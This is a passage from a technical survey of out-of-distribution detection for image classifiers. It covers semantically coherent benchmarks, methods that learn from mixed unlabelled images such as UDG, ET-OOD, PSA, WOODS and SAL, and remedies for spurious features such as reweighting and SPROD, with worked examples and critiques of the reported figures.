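The two scores that use a batch beat the softmax by about 20 points when the unknown images come from a different source than the known images, and by 6 to 9 points when they come from the same source. The smaller gain is harder to attribute to low-level cues and is large by the standards of post-hoc methods. But house numbers are also much further from the known classes in meaning, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference between the columns is due to the source.

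A semantically coherent test would add known objects from the other source, and POT may wrongly reject them. Suppose that half of the slides in a batch at the pathology laboratory come from the new scanner. Their colours shift the batch average, and POT places its virtual outliers further in the same direction. Ordinary slides from the new scanner then lie closer to the outliers than ordinary slides from the old one do, which makes POT more likely to reject them.

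## Can mixed unlabelled images teach a detector to attend to meaning?

Optimal transport can also help to label unlabelled training images. Outlier exposure already trains on extra images, but it assumes that none of them shows a known class. That is hard to guarantee for images gathered in bulk, because millions of photographs from a web crawler will include some dogs, and removing every dog by hand takes a lot of work. Yang and colleagues, who built the semantically coherent benchmark, therefore left the known classes in. Their unlabelled images were the 100,000 training images of Tiny ImageNet, where 6 of the 200 classes are dog breeds.

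Outlier exposure trains a CIFAR-10 classifier to give flat predictions on these dogs and confident ones on the labelled dogs. Suppose the network can't tell the two groups apart. Dogs make up 10% of the labelled images and 3% of the unlabelled ones, and the flat-prediction term has a weight of 0.5. The best probability for "dog" is then

$$p_{\text{dog}} = \frac{0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.03 \times \tfrac{1}{10}}{0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.03} \approx 88\%$$

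The network therefore becomes less confident about all dogs, which brings their scores closer to those of the unknown images. A network that can tell CIFAR-10 dogs from Tiny ImageNet dogs can do better by being confident about the former and giving flat predictions on the latter. The contaminated training set thus rewards attention to data sources, which the benchmark was meant to discourage.

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, outlier exposure lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.94% to 91.87%, which they blame on known objects among the outliers. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) reports a more controlled test with CIFAR-100 as the known classes. With clean outliers, outlier exposure had an accuracy of 75.0% and an average FPR95 of 45.0% over five other datasets. When 90% of the extra images were known ones, accuracy fell to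 73.5% and FPR95 rose to 73.6%, not far below the 79.9% of an ordinary classifier with the softmax score. Some of the loss may come from having fewer outliers rather than from the known images.

### UDG: relabel the pure clusters

Yang and colleagues' remedy is unsupervised dual grouping (UDG), which looks for the known objects and gives them labels. It repeats these steps in every epoch, meaning every pass through the training data:

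1. Compute the features of all images, labelled and unlabelled, and sort them into 1,000 clusters with k-means, which groups nearby points.
2. For each cluster, compute its purity, the share of all its images that carry the label of its most common class.
3. If the purity is above 0.8, give that label to every unlabelled image in the cluster.
4. Train the classifier on the enlarged labelled set, and train it to give flat predictions on the remaining unlabelled images.

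A second output of the network also learns to predict each image's cluster.

Suppose a cluster has 126 labelled dogs, 4 labelled cats and 20 unlabelled images. Its purity is 126/150, or 0.84, which is high enough for UDG to label all 20 as dogs. If 3 of them are bears, the classifier trains on 3 wrong labels. Another cluster contains only dogs, 70 labelled and 80 unlabelled, but its purity is just 70/150, or 0.47, so UDG trains the classifier to give flat predictions on the 80 unlabelled dogs.

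Because unlabelled images count against purity, a cluster can pass in the first epoch only if they make up less than a fifth of it. From the second epoch, labels assigned in the previous epoch count towards purity. If the first cluster stays together, its purity rises to 146/150, with the three wrongly labelled bears now counting towards it, and it can take in 32 more unlabelled images and still pass. But UDG starts again from the original labels each epoch, so a bear that moves to another cluster can lose its wrong label.

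The method depends on features that already group dogs from both sources together. If the Tiny ImageNet dogs form their own cluster, that cluster will contain almost no labelled images and will fail the test.

With the softmax score, FPR95 on the CIFAR-10 benchmark was 58.3% for an ordinary classifier and 50.5% for outlier exposure. Adding the relabelling lowered it to 40.9%, and also predicting clusters lowered it further to 36.2%. Accuracy recovered only to 92.94%.

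### ET-OOD: assign clusters by transport

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that UDG gives correct labels to fewer than 1% of the known objects among the unlabelled images in each epoch. Detection improved steadily as they gave the network more of the true labels. Distances between features seemed to be the weak point, since images of dogs from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet lay at quite different distances from the class average but had much more similar energy scores.

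Their method, ET-OOD, keeps UDG's purity rule but replaces k-means with optimal transport. An extra output of the network gives each image $i$ a probability $p_{ji}$ of belonging to cluster $j$, and an energy score $e_i$ computed from the cluster logits. Then:

1. Each image gets a mass proportional to its energy, and every cluster must receive the same total mass.
2. The transport plan favours placing an image in a cluster where $e_i\,p_{ji}$ is large, with the usual reward for spreading the mass out.
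3. Each image joins a cluster according to the plan, and the clusters that pass the purity test supply the new labels.

Under the stated objective, the share of an image's mass assigned to cluster $j$ is proportional to $u_j\,e^{e_i p_{ji}/\varepsilon}$, where $u_j$ is a weight for the cluster and $\varepsilon$ controls how strongly the mass is spread. For example, if an image has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two equally weighted clusters and $\varepsilon = 1$, the likelier cluster gets 88% of its mass when its energy is 10, but only 55% when its energy is 1. Images that look familiar are therefore assigned mostly to one cluster, while the others are spread over many.

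However, the solution printed in the paper has a different form, in which the energy multiplies all of an image's entries by the same factor. This factor cancels out of the image's shares, so energy can affect the assignment only through the masses. Replacing energy with either of two other uncertainty measures raised FPR95 from 8.5% to 10.9% or 13.5%, so energy helps, but most of the method's gain doesn't depend on it.

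ET-OOD also adds a contrastive loss, which makes the features of two altered copies of an image more similar and pushes those of different images apart. When all methods used the same detection score, FPR95 on the CIFAR-10 benchmark was 21.6% for UDG, 17.8% for UDG with the contrastive loss, 11.4% for transport alone and 8.5% for transport with the contrastive loss.

### PSA: discard the doubtful images

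Peng and colleagues dropped clustering altogether. Predictive sample assignment (PSA) works as follows:

1. Train on the labelled images alone for 30 epochs.
2. Compute the energy scores of all labelled images and set two thresholds, at the 90th and the 30th percentile. (For CIFAR-100, the lower one is the 10th percentile.)
3. In every later epoch, give each unlabelled image above the upper threshold the label that the classifier predicts, treat each one below the lower threshold as unknown, and leave out the rest.
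4. Train again for 200 epochs on the final selection.

PSA has a contrastive loss too, which pulls images of one class together and treats all the unknown images as one additional class.

The discard step and the second round of training both improved detection. FPR95 with the softmax score was 13.1% for the full method, 20.5% without discarding and 19.0% without the second round. A second round made UDG and ET-OOD worse on CIFAR-10, which fits Peng and colleagues' explanation that those methods select too many wrong images.

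Peng and colleagues counted the images that ET-OOD and PSA had selected by the end of training on CIFAR-10. The figures in the table are calculated from their counts and purities, then rounded, so they are approximate.

| Unlabelled images | ET-OOD | PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as known, correctly | 2,351 | 1,897 |
| Labelled as known, wrongly | 14,400 | 470 |
| Treated as unknown, correctly | 74,757 | 84,235 |
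| Treated as unknown, wrongly | 8,500 | 6,400 |
| Discarded | 0 | 7,000 |

ET-OOD assigned about six wrong labels for every right one, so more accurate labelling can't be the whole reason for its good results. PSA avoids nearly all of those errors but finds few of the known objects. If known objects make up 12% of the training images, as they do of the validation images, then about 12,000 training images show them, and PSA trains the classifier to give flat predictions on more than half of those.

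### How much of the gain comes from a new score?

Lu and colleagues' headline is a drop in FPR95 from 36.2% to 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 41.1% on CIFAR-100. But UDG's figures use the softmax score, while ET-OOD's use a temperature-scaled energy score:

$$S_T(x) = T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

With $T = 1$, this is the ordinary energy score. Lu and colleagues say that a large $T$ smooths the scores and widens the gap between known and unknown images. Stretching the scores can't change FPR95, though, so the gain must come from a change in their order. For large $T$,

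$$S_T(x) \approx T \log K + \bar f(x) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}_k f_k(x)}{2T}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average logit. Classification losses barely affect the average, because the softmax ignores the overall level of the logits. The score therefore depends mainly on how much the logits vary between classes, and training for flat predictions removes that variation on outliers.

If one image has logits of $(4, -2, -2)$ and another has $(3.8, 0, -3.8)$, the first scores higher at $T = 1$, 4.00 against 3.82. At $T = 10$ the second scores higher, 11.46 against 11.41, because its logits vary more.

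The next table gives FPR95 in per cent, as Peng and colleagues list it for each combination of method and score.

| Method | CIFAR-10, softmax | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-10, scaled energy | CIFAR-100, softmax | CIFAR-100, energy | CIFAR-100, scaled energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDG | 36.2 | 34.9 | 21.6 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 74.6 |
| ET-OOD | 22.8 | 12.9 | 8.5 | 76.9 | 74.2 | 41.1 |
| PSA | 13.1 | 10.8 | 7.6 | 60.4 | 70.7 | 32.7 |

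On CIFAR-10, changing only the score takes UDG from 36.2% to 21.6%, more than half of the headline improvement. An ordinary classifier trained without unlabelled images reaches 35.0% with the new score, slightly better than UDG with the old score, although its AUROC is much lower (85.7% against 93.8%).

On CIFAR-100, the new score barely helps UDG, and with the softmax score ET-OOD is no better than UDG. The large improvement appears only when ET-OOD is combined with the new score. This comparison is uncertain because the 76.9% comes from Peng and colleagues' re-run of ET-OOD, while the 41.1% matches the figure in Lu and colleagues' paper. PSA's results don't have this problem, and its FPR95 also falls steeply. Its AUROC barely changes, so the new score mostly helps around the 95% threshold.

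The re-run also matters on CIFAR-10, where it gives ET-OOD with the softmax score an FPR95 of 22.8%, compared with the 13.6% Lu and colleagues report. PSA therefore leads by half a point over the reported result, or by nearly ten points over the re-run. The re-run wasn't simply a failed attempt, because its AUROC is better than the reported one (96.3% against 95.6%).

### Learning from the mixture without sorting it

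Katz-Samuels and colleagues' method, WOODS, trains a detector without deciding which mixed images are known. It minimises the share of mixed images that the detector accepts, while limiting rejections to 5% of the labelled images and the classification loss to twice that of the original classifier.

To see why this can work, let $\pi$ be the share of unknown images in the mixture. If the detector accepts 95% of known images, the share of the mixture it accepts is

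$$0.95\,(1 - \pi) + \pi \times \text{FPR95}$$

If 10% of the mixture is unknown ($\pi = 0.1$), a detector with an FPR95 of 50% accepts 90.5% of the mixture, and one with an FPR95 of 10% accepts 86.5%. Both accept 95% of the known images, so the one that accepts less of the mixture accepts fewer unknown images. We can compare them this way without knowing $\pi$ or which images are unknown.

The method replaces each yes-or-no decision with a smooth function of the energy score and adds a penalty for each violated constraint. After every epoch, it adjusts the penalties, increasing their weight if a violation persists.

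The argument holds only if the known images in the mixture look like the labelled ones. They did in the experiments because both came from CIFAR. If the mixture came from Tiny ImageNet instead, a detector could satisfy both constraints by accepting every CIFAR image and rejecting every Tiny ImageNet image. Training with WOODS would then favour the dataset recogniser from the earlier comparison.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, use the same kind of mixture but return to sorting. Their method, SAL, computes the gradient of the loss for each image, which describes how training on that image would change the network's weights. It subtracts the labelled images' average gradient from each mixed image's gradient, then finds the direction along which the results are largest overall. Unknown images tend to have large gradients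 in that direction, so SAL flags the images whose gradients extend furthest along it and trains a separate detector to distinguish them from the labelled images.

With surface textures as the unknown images and CIFAR-100 as the known classes, SAL missed 30% of the unknown images and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the known ones. At those rates, it would flag about 70 unknown and 33 known images in a mixture of 100 unknown and 900 known. Du and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under certain conditions, the final detector comes close to the best possible one despite such errors. Their proof covers only unknown images like those in the mixture.

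When the test images came from the same sources as the mixture, average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 18.9% for outlier exposure, 11.5% for WOODS and 1.9% for SAL. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also trained WOODS on a mixture whose outliers were random web images. Its average FPR95 on the same five test datasets was then 54.3%, which is better than the ordinary energy score's 72.1% but far worse than 11.5%.

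### Do the gains carry over to other sources?

UDG and ET-OOD, like PSA, were trained on Tiny ImageNet, which is also the source of one of the six test sets. The table gives AUROC in per cent for each test set. The ordinary classifier and UDG use the softmax score, and ET-OOD uses the scaled energy score. The "other CIFAR" set is CIFAR-100 when CIFAR-10 is known, and CIFAR-10 when CIFAR-100 is known. Peng and colleagues report only averages for PSA.

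| Test set | CIFAR-10: ordinary | UDG | ET-OOD | CIFAR-100: ordinary | UDG | ET-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 90.8 | 96.4 | 98.9 | 75.9 | 79.5 | 82.9 |
| House numbers | 92.7 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 80.0 | 88.3 | 95.4 |
| Other CIFAR | 87.4 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 78.3 | 76.2 | 68.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 87.3 | 91.9 | 94.2 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 90.3 |
| LSUN | 89.3 | 93.2 | 98.9 | 77.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| Places365 | 88.0 | 92.6 | 96.6 | 80.0 | 79.9 | 79.5 |

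With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, both methods improve on every test set. The gain of about 4 points on CIFAR-100 images is the most encouraging because those images come from the same source as the known ones, so the network must have learned something about the objects.

With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, by contrast, ET-OOD gains 12 points on Tiny ImageNet but loses 10 on CIFAR-10. Missing examples can't fully explain the loss, because Tiny ImageNet shares dogs and several other classes with CIFAR-10, all of them unknown here. A network that had learned to treat dogs as unknown should have rejected CIFAR-10's dogs too. The loss would make sense if the network had instead learned to treat Tiny ImageNet's images as unknown, whatever they show.

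The Tiny ImageNet result itself points the same way. Its test set has 2,502 known objects, which join 10,000 CIFAR-100 images on the ID side. A detector that recognised only the dataset would have an AUROC of

$$\frac{10{,}000 + 2{,}502 \times 0.5}{12{,}502} \approx 90.0\%$$

ET-OOD has an AUROC of 90.3%. Lu and colleagues also report an FPR95 of 1.95% on this set, but at least one of these figures must be wrong. If 95% of ID images score above 98.05% of OOD images, AUROC must be at least $0.95 \times 0.9805$, or 93.1%. The dataset recogniser's FPR95 would be 75%, and replacing 1.95% with that figure would raise ET-OOD's average FPR95 from 41.1% to 53.2%.

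The classification results allow a separate check. As before, we can work out each classifier's accuracy on the known objects from Tiny ImageNet alone.

| Training | CIFAR-10 classes | CIFAR-100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72% | 41% |
| Outlier exposure | 68% | 37% |
| UDG | 68% | 35% |
| ET-OOD | 55% | 14% |

All the methods that trained on Tiny ImageNet became worse at recognising known objects in it. Part of this drop is specific to Tiny ImageNet. With the CIFAR-100 classes, ET-OOD is 27 points less accurate than the ordinary classifier on known objects for Tiny ImageNet, but 13 points less accurate for LSUN and about 9 for Places365.

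PSA averages 94.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the moved images, slightly above the 94.17% of Peng and colleagues' ordinary classifier, so it seems to avoid most of this damage. But another of their tests casts doubt on whether it has learned to attend only to meaning. Following an earlier paper on diffusion models, they counted flipped images as OOD, and PSA reached an AUROC of 96.7% for vertical flips and 78.8% for horizontal ones. They present these as improvements on the diffusion model's 63.2% and 50.5%. By the definition used here, however, a mirrored dog is still a dog, so a detector that attends only to meaning should score 50%.

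## Which methods reduce the influence of spurious features?

Unlabelled images can teach a network what unknown objects look like, but it may still link cows with grass if nearly all its labelled cows stand on grass. Some remedies change how the network trains on its labelled images, some make artificial outliers from those images, and others change only the detection score.

### Reweighting the training images

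Suppose that a training set has 45 waterbirds on water and 5 on land, and 45 landbirds on land and 5 on water. Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make the rare combinations count for more. An image with label $y$ and background $b$ gets the weight

$$w(y, b) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid b)}$$

A waterbird on water has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a waterbird on land has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each of the four groups then has a total weight of 25, so the background no longer predicts the bird. The idea comes from *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021), which used it to improve classification. ("Nuisance" is another term for a spurious feature.)

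If the correlation can change enough between training and use, the ideal classifier for the weighted images has the best worst-case performance. This guarantee requires the image to reveal the background, so that being told the background adds no information about the label. Each class must also appear on each background in training, because no weight can make up for a group with no images. Small groups also make estimates less precise. The 100 weighted images above give estimates about as precise as 36 equally weighted ones would, because so much of the total weight is on the ten rare birds.

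The guarantee covers classification and doesn't ensure better detection. In the earlier Gaussian example, even a classifier that ignored the background detected unknown objects poorly when those objects' core features varied randomly.

On Waterbirds with a 70% correlation, reweighting raised the energy score's AUROC on spurious inputs from 82.1% to 86.9%, a larger gain than Ming and colleagues got from any of the invariance methods. Zhang and Ranganath call the improvement statistically significant, but it is only about 2.1 standard errors with four runs per method, so I would call it borderline on its own. Their tests on several newly generated versions of Waterbirds are better evidence, because reweighting helped on all of them even though they differed greatly in difficulty. Those differences also make it risky to compare Waterbirds figures between papers.

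Many datasets have no background labels, so Zhang and Ranganath suggest using the outer border of each image as a stand-in for the background. They train a separate classifier to predict the bird from the border alone, and use its probabilities in place of $p(y \mid b)$. On Waterbirds, this worked about as well as using the true background labels. The 2021 paper similarly used the parts of chest X-rays outside the lungs as the spurious feature when predicting pneumonia.

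*Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) extends the approach to deliberately corrupted images, for example by shuffling their patches. A corruption is useful only if it destroys the object and preserves the spurious feature. If cows often appear next to dogs, shuffling destroys both animals, so the shuffled image can't capture that correlation. The user still needs some idea of what the spurious feature is.

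### Removing the background from the features

Reweighting changes how the classifier uses the background but leaves most of the information about it in the features. In Zhang and Ranganath's test at a 90% correlation, a separate model distinguished water from land backgrounds using a Waterbirds network's features, with an AUROC of 93.5% after ordinary training and 92.7% after reweighting. A familiar background can therefore still distort a distance score.

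For distance scores, they add a penalty to the weighted classification loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-w(y,b)\,\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, I\big(b;\, \phi(x), y\big)$$

The mutual information $I$ is zero when the features $\phi(x)$ and the label together contain no information about the background. A second network estimates $I$ by predicting the background from the features and the label. It has to be updated after every training step, so the method requires a lot of computation. The penalty applies to the weighted data because the background predicts the class in the original data, so removing all information about the background there would also remove information about the bird.

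Including the label in the penalty also matters. Suppose a known object has a core value $y$ and a background value $b$, both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the network's only feature is $y + b$, minus 1 if the sum exceeds 1. For known objects, this feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the background, so the feature alone gives no information about $b$. If unknown objects have $y$ between −1 and 0, half of them have feature values between 0 and 1 and overlap with the known ones. A penalty that includes the label rules out this feature because $b$ can be calculated from the feature and $y$ together. It would allow $y$ alone as the feature, which separates known from unknown objects perfectly.

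On Waterbirds, the penalty lowered the AUROC for predicting the background from 92.7% to 74.5%, so much of the background information remained. It also improved the detection of spurious inputs with the Mahalanobis distance. On CelebA at a 90% correlation, the results varied too much between runs to show a clear gain.

The penalty can also make detection worse. With house numbers as the unknown images, it lowered the softmax score's AUROC from 96.3% to 69.8%, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 100%. Users therefore have to choose the training method and the score together.

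In another test, with coloured digits, the Mahalanobis distance itself failed. Its AUROC for detecting digits in a new colour fell from 99.5% after ordinary training to 65.0% with the penalty, though results varied widely between runs. Each class in this dataset contained both 0s and 1s, because the digit matched the label only 75% of the time. Zhang and Ranganath's explanation is that without colour, each class forms two clusters, and the class average falls between them, where there are few images.

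### Outliers that keep the background

Outlier exposure could also weaken the link if the outliers had the same backgrounds as the known objects. A network that has learned to give flat predictions on empty lakes has less reason to treat water as evidence of a waterbird. In *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, Sudarshan Regmi makes such outliers from the training images themselves:

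1. For each training image, compute the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to every pixel. It measures how strongly a small change in that pixel would affect the logit.
2. Keep the largest 10% of the gradient values and set the rest to zero.
3. Multiply the result by a large number and add it to the image, which damages the most influential pixels and leaves the others alone.
4. Train the network to classify the original image correctly and to give a flat prediction on the damaged one.

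The network also rescales its features to a fixed length to limit overconfidence. Adding the gradient tends to raise the logit of the true class, so the classifier can give the damaged image an even higher waterbird score, even though a person would see a ruined bird. On a dataset of car models, adding the gradient gave an FPR95 of 40.8% for unknown car models, and subtracting it gave 60.2%.

On Waterbirds with a 90% correlation, Regmi reports an FPR95 of 11.4% and an AUROC of 97.5% on spurious inputs, compared with 60.4% and 77.2% for an ordinary classifier with the softmax score. Part of the gain may come from the different score, because Regmi used ODIN and tuned it on a validation set of OOD images.

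The method uses the classifier to find the object, but the classifier may itself rely on the background. If it recognises waterbirds by the water, the largest gradients may lie in the water, and step 3 would then damage the background and leave the bird intact. The network would learn to be unsure about images that still show a waterbird clearly. Regmi's example images show damage to the birds, so this may not happen much on Waterbirds, where the network had already trained on ImageNet. The risk is greater for a network trained only on biased images.

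It is also unclear how much the choice of pixels matters, since using the whole gradient instead of the top 10% raised FPR95 only from 11.4% to 13.9%. The strength of the damage mattered more. A fixed multiplier of 10 gave an FPR95 of 35.7%, and the best result came from lowering the multiplier from 300 to 30 during training.

On CelebA, adding gradients lowered FPR95 to 46.6%, from 56.0% for the ordinary classifier, but raised AUROC by less than 2 points. Regmi's final setup for CelebA replaced the gradients with random noise, which doesn't target hair, so its gain can't come from removing the object and keeping its surroundings.

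Two earlier methods, as Zohrabi and colleagues describe them, handle objects and backgrounds more explicitly. KIRBY estimates which regions the classifier uses, erases them and fills the gaps with background. BackMix estimates the object's position in the same way, but it keeps the object and its label and replaces background patches with patches from other images. Both have the same circularity, and BackMix mainly helps when the spurious feature is in the background, so it wouldn't break a correlation between hair colour and gender.

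### Several prototypes for each class

SPROD, from Zohrabi and colleagues, needs no retraining. It computes its score from the features of a pretrained network and represents each class by several averages, which avoids the problem with the coloured digits. It works in three stages:

1. Scale every training image's feature vector to length 1, and average the vectors of each class to get one prototype per class.
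2. Assign every training image to the class with the nearest prototype. Split each class into the images assigned correctly and the images mistaken for each other class, and average each group.
3. Move each image to the nearest group within its own class, and compute the averages again.

Stage 2 is based on the assumption that an image mistaken for another class shares a spurious feature with that class. For example, a waterbird on land shares a background with landbirds. With $K$ classes, each class can have up to $K$ prototypes. The detection score is the negative distance to the nearest prototype across all classes.

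Suppose a class has ten waterbirds, eight on water and two on land. Each image has two features, one for the bird's body and one for the background. We skip the scaling to keep the arithmetic simple. All ten birds have a body value of 1. The eight on water have a background value of 2, and the two on land have −0.5 and −1.5. The landbirds have the same values with every sign reversed.

The first waterbird prototype is the average of all the waterbirds, (1, 1.4), and the landbird prototype is (−1, −1.4). The waterbird at (1, −1.5) is 2.9 from its own prototype but 2.0 from the landbird one, so stage 2 puts it in a separate group. The waterbird at (1, −0.5) is slightly closer to its own prototype, so it stays with the eight birds on water and lowers their average to (1, 1.72).

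Stage 3 corrects this by moving the bird at (1, −0.5) to the land group, since it is 2.2 from that average and only 1.0 from the other bird on land. The final prototypes are (1, 2) for waterbirds on water and (1, −1) for waterbirds on land. The table compares the distance to the nearest prototype of either class after stages 1 and 3. The last row is a spurious OOD input, a water scene without a bird, at (0, 2).

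| Image | After stage 1 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight waterbirds on water | 0.60 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land at (1, −0.5) | 1.90 | 0.50 |
| Waterbird on land at (1, −1.5) | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Empty water scene | 1.17 | 1.00 |

After stage 1, the empty scene is closer to a prototype than either bird on land is, so a threshold that accepts all ten birds also accepts the scene. The AUROC is 80%. After stage 3, every bird is closer to a prototype than the scene is, and any threshold between 0.5 and 1.0 separates the birds from the scene.

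### Does refinement push unknown objects away?

In the example, refinement brings the empty scene closer to a prototype. Detection improves only because the two birds on land get closer by much more. Refinement probably brings spurious OOD inputs closer in most cases, because separating the groups moves the main prototype towards the most common background, where those inputs tend to be.

Refinement increases an unknown input's distance to the nearest prototype only if the input was closer to the old prototype than to any of the refined ones. For example, an empty scene with a background value of 1.4 starts exactly 1.00 from the waterbird prototype and ends up 1.08 from the nearest refined one, so the effect is small even here.

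The improvement also depends on how clearly the features represent the object, since extra prototypes correct for uneven backgrounds but not for a weak representation of the object. Suppose the birds' body values are 0.4 and −0.4 instead of 1 and −1. The empty scene then ends up 0.4 from a prototype, still closer than the two birds on land at 0.5, so refinement leaves AUROC at 80%.

The improvement in FPR95 also depends on the mix of test images. If birds on land made up 2% of the known test images instead of 20%, the detector could reject all of them and still accept 95% of the known images. Preventing those rejections would then help people who photograph such birds but have little effect on FPR95.

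Extra prototypes can also make detection worse. If the training set includes a few land photographs labelled "waterbird" in which the bird is too small for the network to detect, stage 2 would probably misclassify them as landbirds and might give them their own prototype. That prototype would match an empty field very well.

### Results on five benchmarks

Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 post-hoc scores on five datasets. Waterbirds and CelebA (here with blond and other hair) had a 90% correlation and the same kinds of unknown inputs as before. The other three datasets go beyond a single spurious feature or a choice between two classes:

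- **UrbanCars** consists of urban and country cars pasted onto urban or country scenes, with a second object beside each car. Both the scene and the object are spurious features. There are 3,606 training images of country cars with everything else rural, but only 10 with everything else urban. The unknown inputs have the scene and the object but no car.
- **Spurious ImageNet** contains real photographs that show a spurious feature without the object it usually accompanies. One example is a bird feeder without a hummingbird, which classifiers label "hummingbird". The known classes are 100 ImageNet classes with such shortcuts.
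- **Animals MetaCoCo**, which Zohrabi and colleagues assembled from an existing collection, has 31,625 photographs of 26 kinds of animal in eight settings, such as grass, snow and water. Each round of testing leaves out two kinds as unknown.

The table gives AUROC and then FPR95, both in per cent, for a pretrained ResNet-50 whose features were not trained further. SHE compares an image with a stored pattern for each class.

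| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals MetaCoCo | Spurious ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 62.3 / 87.9 | 46.0 / 98.7 | 38.5 / 97.3 | 79.7 / 83.8 | 83.1 / 74.1 | 61.9 / 88.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 90.2 / 49.2 | 57.8 / 96.0 | 91.8 / 39.0 | 62.9 / 93.0 | 58.4 / 90.5 | 72.2 / 73.5 |
| SHE | 88.3 / 33.2 | 42.7 / 96.4 | 73.2 / 76.5 | 54.8 / 93.9 | 83.0 / 52.6 | 68.4 / 70.5 |
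| Nearest neighbours | 98.6 / 4.8 | 54.5 / 94.4 | 91.1 / 42.5 | 79.7 / 79.9 | 77.4 / 70.4 | 80.3 / 58.4 |
| SPROD | 98.8 / 4.7 | 61.6 / 93.7 | 97.4 / 19.0 | 82.1 / 70.1 | 85.3 / 58.0 | 85.0 / 49.1 |

On average, SPROD beats nearest neighbours, the second-best method, by 4.7 points of AUROC and 9.3 points of FPR95. (The published abstract gives 4.8 and 9.4.) About half of the FPR95 gain comes from UrbanCars. The two methods perform almost equally on Waterbirds.

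SPROD's main strength is consistency. It has the highest AUROC on all five datasets, while the second-best method varies across most of them and is sometimes very close. Relative Mahalanobis reaches 81.9% on Animals MetaCoCo, and GradNorm, a score based on gradients, reaches 85.2% on Spurious ImageNet. SPROD leads the best competitor on each dataset by an average of 2.0 AUROC points. This average slightly understates SPROD's advantage, because a user can't know in advance which competitor will do best.

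CelebA remains unsolved, even with SPROD. Zohrabi and colleagues also tested SPROD on house numbers, LSUN and iSUN, where its AUROC was at least 99.9% for all five sets of known classes. This result adds little evidence for SPROD, because nearest neighbours did almost as well and low-level cues make these test sets easy.

Replacing the splitting rule with k-means, using the same number of prototypes per class, lowered average AUROC only from 85.0% to 84.2% and left FPR95 almost unchanged. The splitting rule helped most on CelebA (61.6% against 57.3%), while k-means did slightly better on Animals MetaCoCo and Spurious ImageNet. So the classifier's mistakes help identify the groups when the correlation is strong, but ordinary clustering gives most of the same benefit.

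### How much does the pretrained network contribute?

The near-perfect Waterbirds results are due in large part to the network's pretraining on ImageNet. ImageNet includes many birds, so the network's features can already distinguish a bird from an empty lake. Fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, though SPROD still performed best. Ming and colleagues fine-tuned their networks, as did Regmi, so their baselines had a harder task.

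Zohrabi and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten pretrained networks. The table gives the average AUROC over the five datasets for five of them.

| Network | Maximum softmax probability | Nearest neighbours | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61.1 | 77.7 | 83.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 61.9 | 80.3 | 85.0 |
| DINOv2 (small) | 70.2 | 79.7 | 87.2 |
| Swin-B | 70.8 | 84.3 | 90.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 72.0 | 86.1 | 89.8 |

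Replacing the softmax with nearest neighbours gains 10 to 18 points, and switching from nearest neighbours to SPROD gains another 4 to 8. A better network can matter as much as the switch to SPROD, since nearest neighbours with ConvNeXt-B has a higher average than SPROD with ResNet-50.

All ten networks were pretrained, so the table can't show how well SPROD would work without pretraining. A fair test would train a network from scratch on a biased dataset and apply SPROD to its features. Results with CLIP also suggest that much of SPROD's performance comes from pretraining. On Waterbirds, MCM reached an AUROC of 98.4% using CLIP and the two class names, with no Waterbirds training images. SPROD reached 99.0% with the same CLIP model.

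Animals MetaCoCo is the most realistic of the five tests because its unknown inputs show a new animal rather than just an empty scene. SPROD improves AUROC on this test by only 2.4 points over plain softmax, probably because a fox is hard to distinguish from a wolf on any background.

### What must each method know in advance?

None of the methods needs hand-drawn outlines of the objects, but they differ in what else they need. All of them use class labels.

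| Method | Labels for the spurious feature | Position of the object | Validation outliers | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Yes, or a stand-in | Only if the border is the stand-in | No | Yes |
| Reweighting with the penalty | Yes, or a stand-in | Only if the border is the stand-in | No | Yes, with a second network |
| Gradient-based outliers | No | Estimated from gradients | Yes | Yes |
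| SPROD | No | No | No | No |

SPROD depends on a network whose features already represent what makes an unknown object different. If the first prototypes classify every training image correctly, SPROD has nothing to split and reduces to the distance to a class average.

A pathology laboratory might have scanned most of its tumour slides on one scanner and most of its healthy slides on another. Because it knows which scanner produced each slide, it could use reweighting if each scanner produced some slides of every class. SPROD would be easier to try, but a network pretrained on everyday photographs may not represent the differences between tumours. The laboratory could check this by leaving one known tumour type out of the prototypes and measuring how often SPROD accepts slides of that type from each scanner.

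## Which images belong in a detection benchmark?

A laboratory that leaves one tumour type out of training can trust that its "unknown" slides show that type, because a pathologist has labelled them. Public out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet classifiers are less reliable, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes include plates, poles and oranges, and almost any large collection of photographs shows some of these classes.

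For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked 400 random images from each of 12 "unknown" test sets for ImageNet objects. The table gives the share of images that contained one, ignoring unclear cases.

| Test set | Contents | Known objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes | 59.5 |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi | 57.0 |
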